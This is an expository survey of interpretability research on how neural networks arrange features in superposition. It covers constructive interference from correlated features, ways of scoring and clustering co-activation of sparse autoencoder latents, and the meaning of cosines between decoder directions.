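If the other features are unrelated to feature i, the interference is noise. The network should then keep ‖wᵢ‖² close to 1, so that the signal comes through at full strength, and use a negative offset and the ReLU to filter out the noise. But if feature i usually occurs with features that overlap with it, the interference is evidence that feature i is present, so it can contribute to the reading.

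In the simplest case, two features always occur together and share one dimension. Each feature has a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. When both have strength 1, the activation is 1.41 and the reading for each feature is exactly 1, so the reconstruction is perfect without any filtering. Half of each reading is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other feature.

In general, this works when the covariance matrix of the features, which records how every pair varies together, has rank no greater than the number of dimensions m. All the variation in the features then fits into an m-dimensional subspace, and a network without a ReLU can reconstruct the features exactly by projecting onto it. If each feature is measured from its average, the interference on feature i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, which is the part that the feature's own signal leaves out.

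Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some variation falls outside the subspace. This variation can make an absent feature look slightly present, and a ReLU with a negative offset can suppress these false readings. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect networks both to use overlap where it helps and to filter out the remaining interference.

This also shows what a randomly placed copy can lose. Take four features in a plane, where a₁ and a₂ always occur together, b₁ and b₂ always occur together, and the two pairs never coincide. The network has two perpendicular directions, each of length 0.71, and puts two features on each:

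| Features sharing a direction | Activation for the a pair | Activation for the b pair | Readings for a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ when the a pair is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ with a₂, b₁ with b₂ | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The two layouts use the same directions, and the features have the same labels and firing patterns in both. But in the second layout, both pairs produce the same activation, so no later layer could learn to tell them apart. Mendel is right about this case. The objection to his argument is also right, because a copier who knew which features occur together would know which layout to use.

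The helpful arrangement also has smaller weights. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. In the filtering solution, each represented feature needs a direction of length close to one, so if every feature is represented, the sum is about d, the number of features. In the projection, the sum is exactly m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the filtering solution's sum is about 10,000 and the projection's is 200. Weight decay and a shortage of dimensions should therefore both push a network towards an arrangement that follows the correlations.

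### Twelve features in a ring

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with twelve features representing the months. For each sample, they picked a month, added a little noise to its position on the ring, and made each feature more likely to be active the closer it was to that position. They then trained networks with 2 to 12 dimensions, both with and without a ReLU.

The network without a ReLU keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so with two dimensions it puts the months on a circle. By symmetry, each month's direction has a squared length of 2/12, so a month's own signal contributes only a sixth of its full reading. The rest has to come from the other months.

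With a ReLU, the outcome depended on the number of dimensions. Below six, the network also arranged the months in a circle. From six to ten, it paired months that rarely occur together and pointed them in opposite directions, so that the ReLU could remove the negative interference between them. At twelve, every month had its own perpendicular direction, and the weights no longer showed the circle. For data arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere, the two kinds of network likewise agreed when they had two or three dimensions and diverged when they had more.

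The same correlations produced a circle, a set of opposite pairs, or no visible structure. Reproducing the arrangement therefore requires knowing the network's capacity as well as the correlations.

### Ten thousand words

The larger experiment uses real text with known features. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each feature is the presence or absence of one word in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network has to compress and then recover the list of words present in a block, which doesn't include their order.

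In these articles, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The months form a circle when their data is plotted along its two main directions of variation, and so do the month directions learned by a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions. No two of these learned directions were perpendicular. To check that the network was using interference rather than filtering it out, the researchers trained a new decoder without a ReLU. This decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, meaning that its reconstruction accounted for 98% of their variation.

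Seasonal words line up with the months they occur with, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas". The network put the months in the calendar order that Mendel emphasised, even though the calendar was useful only for remembering which words were present.

Words also formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were distinct in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but adding weight decay to the larger network restored them, as the argument about weights predicts. They also appeared with two other mapping methods, so they aren't an artefact of UMAP. The researchers reproduced the main results on a second text collection, OpenWebText, and found clusters and a month circle in a small transformer, the type of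 network behind language models. However, they trained this transformer to report which words had already appeared, not to predict the next one.

Individual words show the two mechanisms working together. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames have an R² above 0.5 on held-out text, but it falls to near zero when the network is given each word alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of held-out samples containing "Beatles". For the unit "mbar", neighbours such as "barometric" helped in every sample. When the related words appear without the target, the ReLU and a negative offset suppress the false positive. As a result, the network tends to miss the target when it appears in an unusual context.

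Helpful interference alone is enough to reconstruct only a minority of the vocabulary. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU reached an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell short with both decoders. Groups of words also lose their structure at different widths. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, were still in order. It's hard to say where a given group of features in a language model would fall in this range.

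A word can appear near related words even when the network represents it poorly. When Prieto and colleagues mapped only words with an R² below 0.3, the words still clustered by meaning. Even in the network with 200 dimensions, which reconstructed many of these words only partially, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The researchers attribute this to the network projecting a rare word onto directions that the word shares with related words, which puts it in the right neighbourhood but preserves little about the word itself. Plausible neighbours on a map of a dictionary are therefore poor evidence that a particular feature is well represented.

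### Structure without correlation

Some networks develop ordered shapes even when nothing in their data is correlated. To explain these shapes, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, which a linear classifier can recover. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a longitude, which a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover.

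They trained one network on the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Given two cities, it had to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others. The network seems to have stored each city's coordinates and subtracted them, which is an easy way to solve the task. A linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities predicted those of the others with an R² of 0.98, and plotting its predictions gave a recognisable map. A second network learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12. Its number embeddings contained circles because it stored sines and cosines.

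The researchers then checked whether the networks depended on these directions:

| Accuracy | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Keeping only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Removing only the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Keeping only the value-coding directions removed more than 90% of the dimensions, so most of the network's performance on the task depends on a small subspace. In these two networks, the shape exists because the task requires those values, and no table of co-activations would reveal the shape. Rearranging the cities at random would destroy the information the network uses to answer.

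### How much the correlations explain

Mendel's claim that the placement of features matters is well supported. Random placement is harmless in the toy models with independent features, but it can do harm when features occur together or when the network computes with stored values.

Mendel's stronger claim, that the arrangement lies outside superposition, is now harder to defend for clusters and circles. Prieto and colleagues produced both from features that each have one direction, using only correlated data, limited space and, in some cases, weight decay. For networks like these, a copier who had the training details and a table of how often each pair of features fires together could probably recover much of the arrangement. The table for 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, so Mendel's doubt that anyone could understand it still applies, though each entry has a plain meaning, unlike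 an entry in a decoder matrix.

The researchers go further and say that rich geometry "can be explained away" as structure inherited from the data, without any functional role in the network's calculations. Their experiments show that this is possible, because correlations are enough to produce a circle in a network that has no use for one. But a language model might still use the circle it inherits, and there is separate evidence that some models compute with such shapes. To tell inherited structure from value coding, the researchers suggest checking whether the shape matches the features' co-activation. This test can't distinguish the two for months in a language model. Months are correlated in text, and their order is also useful for answering questions about dates, so both explanations predict a circle. The researchers suggest that a single feature might combine the two kinds of coding,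 and they leave separating them in realistic models to future work.

The results from these networks have also not been shown to hold for sparse dictionaries. Mendel drew his evidence from SAE latents, whereas Prieto and colleagues read the directions from the weights of the network that stored the features. They propose their word data as a benchmark for SAEs, since its true geometry is known, but did not train any SAEs on it.

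Of Mendel's three outcomes, constructive interference most resembles an addition to superposition, because one mechanism accounts for both clusters and circles. It is not yet a full theory, because the researchers have no complete mathematical account of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out. Value-coding features are harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, under which a longer vector means that a feature is more strongly present. Lengthening a vector that stores a cosine changes the cosine, possibly to a value outside the range from −1 to 1.

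## Measuring which features fire together

Several arguments about geometry relied on a table of how often each pair of features occurs together. A researcher can build one for the latents of a trained dictionary by running text through the model and counting how often each pair fires together. The results depend on what counts as firing, how close together two firings must be to count as co-occurring, and how the researcher turns the counts into scores and uses the scores to group latents.

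### From activations to counts

Researchers measure co-activation from a matrix with one row per token and one column per latent. Each entry is the latent's activation strength on that token, and nearly all entries are zero. To count how often latents fire together, researchers first mark each entry as either firing or not firing.

The simplest rule counts a latent as firing whenever its activation strength is above zero. Weak activations tend to be less specific, as Bricken and colleagues documented for an Arabic-script latent, so many researchers use a higher threshold. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) required a strength above 1 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, also working in 2024, required 1.5 in GPT-2 small.

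A single activation threshold for the whole dictionary, such as 1, treats latents unequally, because a latent whose activations rarely exceed it is rarely counted. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how common latents are using the median of all positive activations in the dictionary as the threshold. This discards half of all firings, but it can discard nearly all of one latent's firings and few of another's. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each latent its own threshold.

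Two latents can fire on the same token or only within the same stretch of text. Clarke and colleagues counted co-activations on individual tokens, while Li and colleagues counted them within blocks of 256 tokens, using at most four blocks from any document. The knowledge-graph study, which used a textbook, marked a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed the threshold, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there.

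Longer windows make every latent look more common. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of 256-token blocks, and one that fires on 0.1% of tokens would appear in 23%. The firings of real latents cluster in particular documents, so the true shares are lower, but the effect is still large.

The window also affects which relations the counts can show. Joint firing on a token reflects properties that the token has together, while joint firing within a block mostly reflects what the text is about. For example, a "Monday" latent and a "Tuesday" latent should never fire on the same token, since no token names both days, but they would often both fire in a block of text about opening hours.

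### Scores for a pair

Once the researcher has chosen a threshold and a window, every pair of latents i and j has a two-by-two table of counts:

| | j fires | j silent |
|---|---|---|
| i fires | a | b |
| i silent | c | d |

The four counts add up to n, the number of tokens or blocks. All the common scores come from this table:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) |
| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) |
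| Overlap | a / (a + min(b, c)) |
| Simple matching | (a + d) / n |
| Conditional probability of j given i | a / (a + b) |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log [ a n / ((a + b)(a + c)) ] |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) |
| Normalised mutual information | I / √(Hᵢ Hⱼ) |

PMI compares the number of joint firings with the number expected if the latents were independent. The mutual information I averages the same comparison over all four cells:

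I = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x and y are the on/off states of the two latents. The entropy Hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) measures how uncertain latent i's state is, where pᵢ is the latent's firing frequency.

Pearson correlation can use the strengths themselves, without a threshold:

r = Σₜ (zᵢₜ − z̄ᵢ)(zⱼₜ − z̄ⱼ) / √( Σₜ (zᵢₜ − z̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (zⱼₜ − z̄ⱼ)² )

The index t runs over tokens or blocks, and a bar marks an average. If we replace the strengths with ones and zeros, r equals phi.

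Suppose there are 10,000 blocks. In the first three columns below, latents i and j each fire in 100 blocks, and only the number of blocks where both fire changes. In the last column, i fires in 1,000 blocks and j fires in 100 of those and nowhere else, as a "labrador" latent might if i were a "dog" latent.

| Score | 50 shared | 1 shared (independent) | None shared | j nested in i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
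| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple matching | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.910 |
| Probability of j given i | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| PMI (natural log) | 3.9 | 0 | −∞ | 2.3 |
| Phi | 0.495 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.32 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

Simple matching is nearly useless here because it counts blocks where neither latent fires as agreement. There are so many of these blocks that a strongly related pair scores 0.990 and an unrelated pair 0.980. Jaccard and Dice exclude them. These two measures always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score.

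Phi stays close to zero even when two rare latents never fire together. If each fires in a share p of blocks, phi cannot go below −p/(1 − p), so it could reach −0.5 only if each fired in at least a third of blocks. In this example, finding no shared blocks would be weak evidence of exclusion, since it would happen by chance about 37% of the time. But with the same frequencies and 10 million blocks, chance predicts 1,000 shared blocks. Finding none would be overwhelming evidence that the latents exclude each other, yet phi would still be −0.01.

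PMI does capture exclusion, but it is unstable for rare latents. If two latents each fire in only one of 10,000 blocks, and it is the same block, their PMI is 9.2, far higher than that of the pair with 50 shared blocks.

Normalised mutual information cannot distinguish latents that tend to fire together from latents that tend not to. If two latents each fire in half of all blocks, they score 1 whether they always fire together or never do. The phi coefficient is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

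Measuring nested latents requires a score that allows for their different firing frequencies. The phi of 0.30 in the last column is the highest possible for latents that fire in 1,000 and 100 blocks, so a strict cut-off on phi would drop a perfect hierarchy. The overlap score and the conditional probability of i given j are both 1 for the same pair. None of these scores can recover a hierarchy that absorption has hidden.

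### Turning scores into groups

The scores define a graph in which each latent is a node and each link is weighted by the pair's score. Almost every pair has some non-zero score, so researchers usually drop the weak links before looking for groups. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) builds a different kind of graph, one for each latent, which links the tokens that appear around that latent's firings.

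One way to find groups is to take connected components, which are sets of latents joined by chains of links. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) show how sensitive this method is to the cut-off. Their driving model plans a path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They trained an SAE with 384 latents on the last layer before the model produces paths, and recorded which latents fired in 106,360 scenes. After dropping latents that fired in less than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, they computed phi for every pair of the remaining 258 and kept components with at least three members.

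| Lowest phi for a link | Number of groups | Latents in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

At a threshold of 0.20, nearly all latents merge, because a single chain of moderate correlations is enough to join two unrelated latents. Large dictionaries merge even more easily. If links fell at random, a giant component would start to form at about 129 links among 258 latents (0.4% of all pairs), but at about 8,000 links among 16,000 latents (0.006% of all pairs).

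At 0.35, the four groups correspond to slow and fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group and recovered the driving instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The model receives both the instruction and the car's recent motion as inputs, which makes the high accuracy less surprising. The four groups remained at 0.40, though the largest shrank by a third.

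Modularity offers a way to find groups without relying on chains. It compares the weight of the links inside groups with the weight expected by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of latent i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. For example, six latents might form two triangles joined by a single link. Connected components would put all six in one group, which gives Q = 0. Putting each triangle in its own group gives Q = 0.36, so a method that maximises modularity separates them.

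Gagvani and colleagues checked their four groups using modularity, which needs no cut-off. It gave 94.3% of the latents the same label as the original grouping. Louvain and Leiden are widely used algorithms for finding groups with high modularity.

These algorithms can still produce groups that mix subjects. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), the Louvain algorithm put latents for two unrelated names, "allen" and "adams", in one group of 24 on a graph of Pearson correlations. It also found a group of 11 latents about the programming language C++ on a graph of Jaccard scores.

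Li and colleagues instead sorted features into a few very large groups. They counted how often features fired together in 50,000 documents from The Pile, a mixed text collection, and applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a preset number of groups. Using phi as the score and asking for two groups, they found one active mainly on code and mathematics and another active mainly on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. At this scale, the groups seem to correspond to types of document, as we would expect from block-level counts.

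### Parents and children

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for hierarchies within a dictionary. They trained SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text. The texts were the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers, so two latents fired together if they were active on the same abstract.

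They kept only latents that a language model could describe well, and built what they call feature families in four steps:

1. Divide each joint count by the number of times latent i fires, which gives the probability of j given i, and drop values below 0.1.
2. Build a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that contains no loops.
3. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, so that general latents become parents.
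4. Collect each parent with its descendants, then remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all.

The typical family had five to seven latents. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's latents. The median F1 of these predictions ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six dictionaries. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the researchers' quality standard.

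The procedure would return parents and children even from data without a hierarchy, because the frequency rule gives every link a direction. A latent that fires on more than 10% of abstracts can also become a parent by accident, because its conditional probability passes the cut-off even given latents it is independent of.

A better test is whether the children occur with their parent but not with one another. In the two smaller astronomy dictionaries, they occurred with the parent about 11 times as much as with one another, which is good evidence of a hierarchy. In the largest machine-learning dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2, which seems too low to call those groups families.

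### Latents that need their neighbours

If latents fired independently, a person could interpret each latent's label on its own. Clarke and colleagues tested for independence by comparing how often latents fired together with the product of their separate firing frequencies. They used seven dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 49,152, and dictionaries for several layers of Gemma 2 2B.

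Many pairs of latents fired together less often than they would if they were independent, and a minority fired together more often. The excess co-occurrence shrank as the dictionaries got wider. Most latents had no strong links to others.

To find groups of latents that fire together, the search scored pairs by Jaccard similarity and raised the cut-off until the largest connected component had at most 200 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the first search gave a very high cut-off because many latents fired together on the beginning-of-sequence token. The counts were useful only after such special tokens were excluded. Groups were smaller in wider dictionaries, but this is harder to interpret than the raw counts because the search picks a different cut-off for each dictionary.

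For each promising group, they collected passages that activated its latents and plotted the activation strengths using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

One group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A hub latent is active throughout, and others respond to "some of" and "all of". When these two fire together, the phrase tends to be something in between, such as "most of". The phrase is more like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and more like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. No label in the group mentions "many", so a reader who checked the latents one at a time would miss this.

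A clearer example is the days-of-the-week group in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has one latent for each day and a hub linked to them. Examined alone, the hub misleadingly looks like a second "Tuesday" latent. The joint counts show that it fires alongside whichever day latent is active when the token has no space in front of it. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British versus American spelling and for words ending in "-ist" versus "-ism".

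A third group of latents separates uses of "how", as in "how difficult this is" and "how did you meet?". Several of these latents fire at once on phrases that could be read either way. Clarke and colleagues suggest this may reflect the model's uncertainty about the meaning. The same pattern could also arise if the activation lies between two decoder directions and the SAE needs both to reconstruct it.

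Grouping latents by how often they fire together can also leave out latents that belong together. In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, one group of latents covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". The latent that fires most strongly on "one" has a decoder direction very close to a probe's direction for number words, but it rarely fires with the latents in the group. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the reason.

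It is unclear how common such cases are. Clarke and colleagues picked these examples by searching for groups they could interpret, and they describe most latents as interpretable on their own, even within a group. Showing that the model uses a group as a unit would also require interventions, such as switching off the group's latents together.

### Groups as a summary of training data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset, in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. They found individual latents too narrow for this because of feature splitting, so they first grouped latents that fired together.

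One study used a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recorded whether each latent fired anywhere in a text sample, computed normalised mutual information for every pair, and kept the 1% of pairs with the highest values. They then ran the Leiden community-detection algorithm on the resulting graph and discarded groups with fewer than four latents, which left 814 groups.

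A percentage cut-off fixes the number of links in advance. With 65,000 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs, so the top 1% is about 21 million links, or roughly 650 per latent. The rule would keep that many even if some didn't reflect a real relation. And since the score doesn't show whether two latents fire together more or less often than chance predicts, some links could join latents that tend not to fire together, particularly latents that each fire in many samples.

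For each group, Bhalla and colleagues then used about 260,000 preference pairs to measure whether its latents fired more in the chosen or the rejected responses. These differences predicted how the groups' activity in the model's own responses would change after training, with an R² of 0.9. This is a strong result for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the grouping contributed. Anyone repeating the work would need clarification, because the main text places the SAE at layer 24 and the appendix places it at layer 20, and the two name different training texts.

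### Shared topics, indirect links and rare latents

Two latents can score highly just because they fire on the same topic, even if they have little else to do with each other. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks are about mathematics, and that two latents each fire in 100 of those and nowhere else. If they are independent within the mathematics blocks, they will share about 10 blocks. If they were independent across all 10,000 blocks, they would share only about one. The pair therefore occurs together ten times as often as expected by chance across the whole collection, with a phi of 0.09.

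Scoring each document type separately would remove this effect where the types are known, as in The Pile, but it can't remove the effect of unlabelled topics. Whether to remove the effect also depends on the research question, since a shared topic is a distraction when studying grammar but the main finding when sorting documents.

Pairwise scores also don't distinguish direct links from indirect ones. Suppose latent A tends to fire with B, and B with C, but A and C are connected only through B. The phi between A and C is then the product of the other two. If those are both 0.6, A and C have a phi of 0.36, just above the driving study's cut-off of 0.35. Researchers can try to separate direct from indirect links by fitting Ising couplings to many latents at once.

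Related features are harder to identify in larger dictionaries because there are more pairs to test. A dictionary with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. If a researcher tested each pair with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, about 128,000 unrelated pairs would appear related.

Counting on single tokens takes less computation than you would expect from these numbers, because only active latents need counting. With 30 latents active on a token, as in GPT-2 small, each token adds to the counts of only 435 pairs. Counting over blocks takes more computation because many more latents fire somewhere in each block.

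For very wide dictionaries, the shortage of data is probably a bigger problem than the amount of computation. In a dictionary with a million latents and 100 active per token, the average latent fires on one token in 10,000. Two such latents, if independent, would fire together about once in 100 million tokens. A few co-activations in a smaller sample could therefore be evidence that two latents tend to fire together. It is harder to detect that they fire together less often than chance, because even a billion tokens would give only about ten expected co-activations for comparison.

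## Measuring how feature directions are arranged

A researcher can measure the angles between feature directions without running any text through the model, because the decoder matrix contains every direction. Decoder directions normally have length one, so the cosine between two of them is their dot product.

To judge the cosine between two feature directions, we need to compare it with the cosines between random directions. In n dimensions, these average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far outside the random range, although the two directions are 73 degrees apart.

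A latent's nearest neighbour is the latent whose direction has the highest cosine with its own. Every latent has one, even in a dictionary of random directions. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma's space, a direction's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. The cosines in a list of neighbours are therefore as important as the labels.

The cosines between all pairs of latents form the Gram matrix, DᵀD, where the columns of D are the decoder directions. A common summary is mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two latents. It depends only on the most extreme pair, so a single pair of latents with opposite directions raises it to its maximum of 1.

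The average squared cosine describes the whole dictionary, and it cannot reach zero when there are more directions than dimensions. With 16,000 latents in 2,304 dimensions, its square root, the root mean square cosine, is at least 0.019. Random directions have a value of 0.021, so they are almost as spread out as possible by this measure.

### Groups and maps

Clustering methods sort directions into groups. K-means assigns each direction to the nearest of a preset number of centres, while spectral clustering uses the cosines between pairs of directions. Both return the number of groups the researcher chooses, even if the directions have no natural grouping. Clustering by cosine can also fail to group latents that jointly represent one continuous quantity.

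Mapping methods such as UMAP and t-SNE don't need a preset number of groups. UMAP builds its layout from links between each point and its nearest neighbours. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions to give similar probabilities.

Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map the directions from three dictionaries, of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, together. The latents for base64 text formed one cluster on the map, and those for Arabic script formed another.

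Bricken and colleagues suggest that such latents have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, several latents might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them would predict a space and a capital letter next. They would then need to produce similar neuron activations. Latents that never fire on the same token could therefore have similar directions, which counts of joint firing would not predict.

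A flat map distorts a high-dimensional arrangement. Twelve directions can all be at the same angle to one another in a high-dimensional space, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. Both methods also adjust their scale to the local density, so the size of a cluster on the map is a poor measure of how tightly its directions are packed. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, and some settings produce clusters from random data. Two latents that represent the same quantity with opposite directions may land on opposite sides of the map.

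It is therefore safer to find groups in the full space and use the map only to display them. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead used UMAP to reduce activations and sparse codes to 50 dimensions before clustering them, so its groups may reflect some of UMAP's distortions.

### The choice of inner product

A cosine depends on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The usual rule multiplies matching entries and adds the products, but a model's behaviour doesn't always give a reason to prefer that rule over others. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the final step of a language model.

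In that step, the model has a context vector λ(x) for the text so far and an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of each next token is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Only the dot products between context vectors and token vectors matter. We can apply any invertible matrix A to the token vectors if we apply the matching inverse, A⁻ᵀ, to the context vectors. In this example, A turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (1, 0) alone:

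| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for token A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for token B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the tokens | 0.71 | 0 |
| Context vector | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Dot products with A and B | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, so we can't determine from its predictions whether the two tokens are similar or perpendicular. Subtracting the same vector from every token vector also leaves the predictions unchanged.

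Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently of each other, as the language of a text and the sex of its subject can. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Moving the context vector along the "animal" direction should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "eagle". This requires every animal token's vector to have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, so the difference between any two of them is perpendicular to it. The vector for "mammal" is therefore the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part. A category with the members mammal, bird, reptile and fish is represented as a polytope, a solid with one corner for each member.

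The parent and child vectors themselves are not perpendicular. If the shared part and the added part have equal length, their cosine is 0.71. Absorption produced the same cosine for two perpendicular features in the toy example, so a cosine like that between an "animal" latent and a "mammal" latent could come from the model's own hierarchy or from the sparsity penalty.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and found the predicted pattern. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the code on categories that should not have shown it. Words for joy and sadness came out perpendicular, as did categories filled with random objects. The same patterns appeared when they replaced the model's token vectors with random ones.

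Their explanation is that whitening makes token vectors as perpendicular as possible. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens in six dimensions, and whitening has made their vectors exactly perpendicular, each with length one. We can invent a category, "blegg", that contains tokens a, b and c. Under Park and colleagues' scaling, its vector is the average of the three. The dot product of "blegg" with a is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. "Blegg" is therefore perpendicular to the difference between a and "blegg", just as "animal" should be to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". (The example as published uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this relation fails.)

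Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. But even random vectors in that space have dot products within about 0.02 of zero. Golechha and colleagues conclude that only dot products clearly closer to zero than this would be evidence of structure.

The random categories and random token vectors make this objection convincing. The result for joy and sadness is weaker, because words for the two emotions appear in similar contexts, so their vectors need not point in opposite directions.

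In slides on the work, Park and colleagues also compared the cosines between concepts with their distances in the WordNet hierarchy, using shuffled vectors as a control. The objection seems to apply here too. In the six-token example, the category "blegg" and the token a have a cosine of 0.58 only because the category contains the token. Categories that share tokens tend to have similar vectors in any space, so nearby WordNet concepts would look similar even with arbitrary token vectors.

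Park and colleagues' theory covers only the final step of the model, but most SAEs are trained on earlier layers. An SAE effectively uses the usual inner product because it minimises ordinary squared error. Stretching the activations along some directions before training would change both the dictionary and its cosines.

### Decoder products and encoder products

A latent has an encoder direction as well as a decoder direction, so a pair of latents has more than one dot product. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate two of them:

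- The decoder-to-decoder product, dᵢ · dⱼ, measures how far the two latents' contributions to the reconstruction overlap. It is the same in both directions.
- The encoder-to-decoder product, wᵢ · dⱼ, measures how much the contribution of latent j changes the encoder's reading for latent i. Swapping i and j can change it.

Suppose two latents have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. When both latents have strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). If each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, both readings are 1.6, because each includes 0.6 from the other latent. With encoder directions w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), both readings are 1. The latents' contributions to the activation overlap just as much as before, but neither reading now includes anything from the other latent.

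Neither product shows whether an overlap ever matters in practice, since two latents can have similar directions and never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define effective interference as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Very different pairs can have the same value:

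| Decoder cosine | Tokens where both fire | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.005 |

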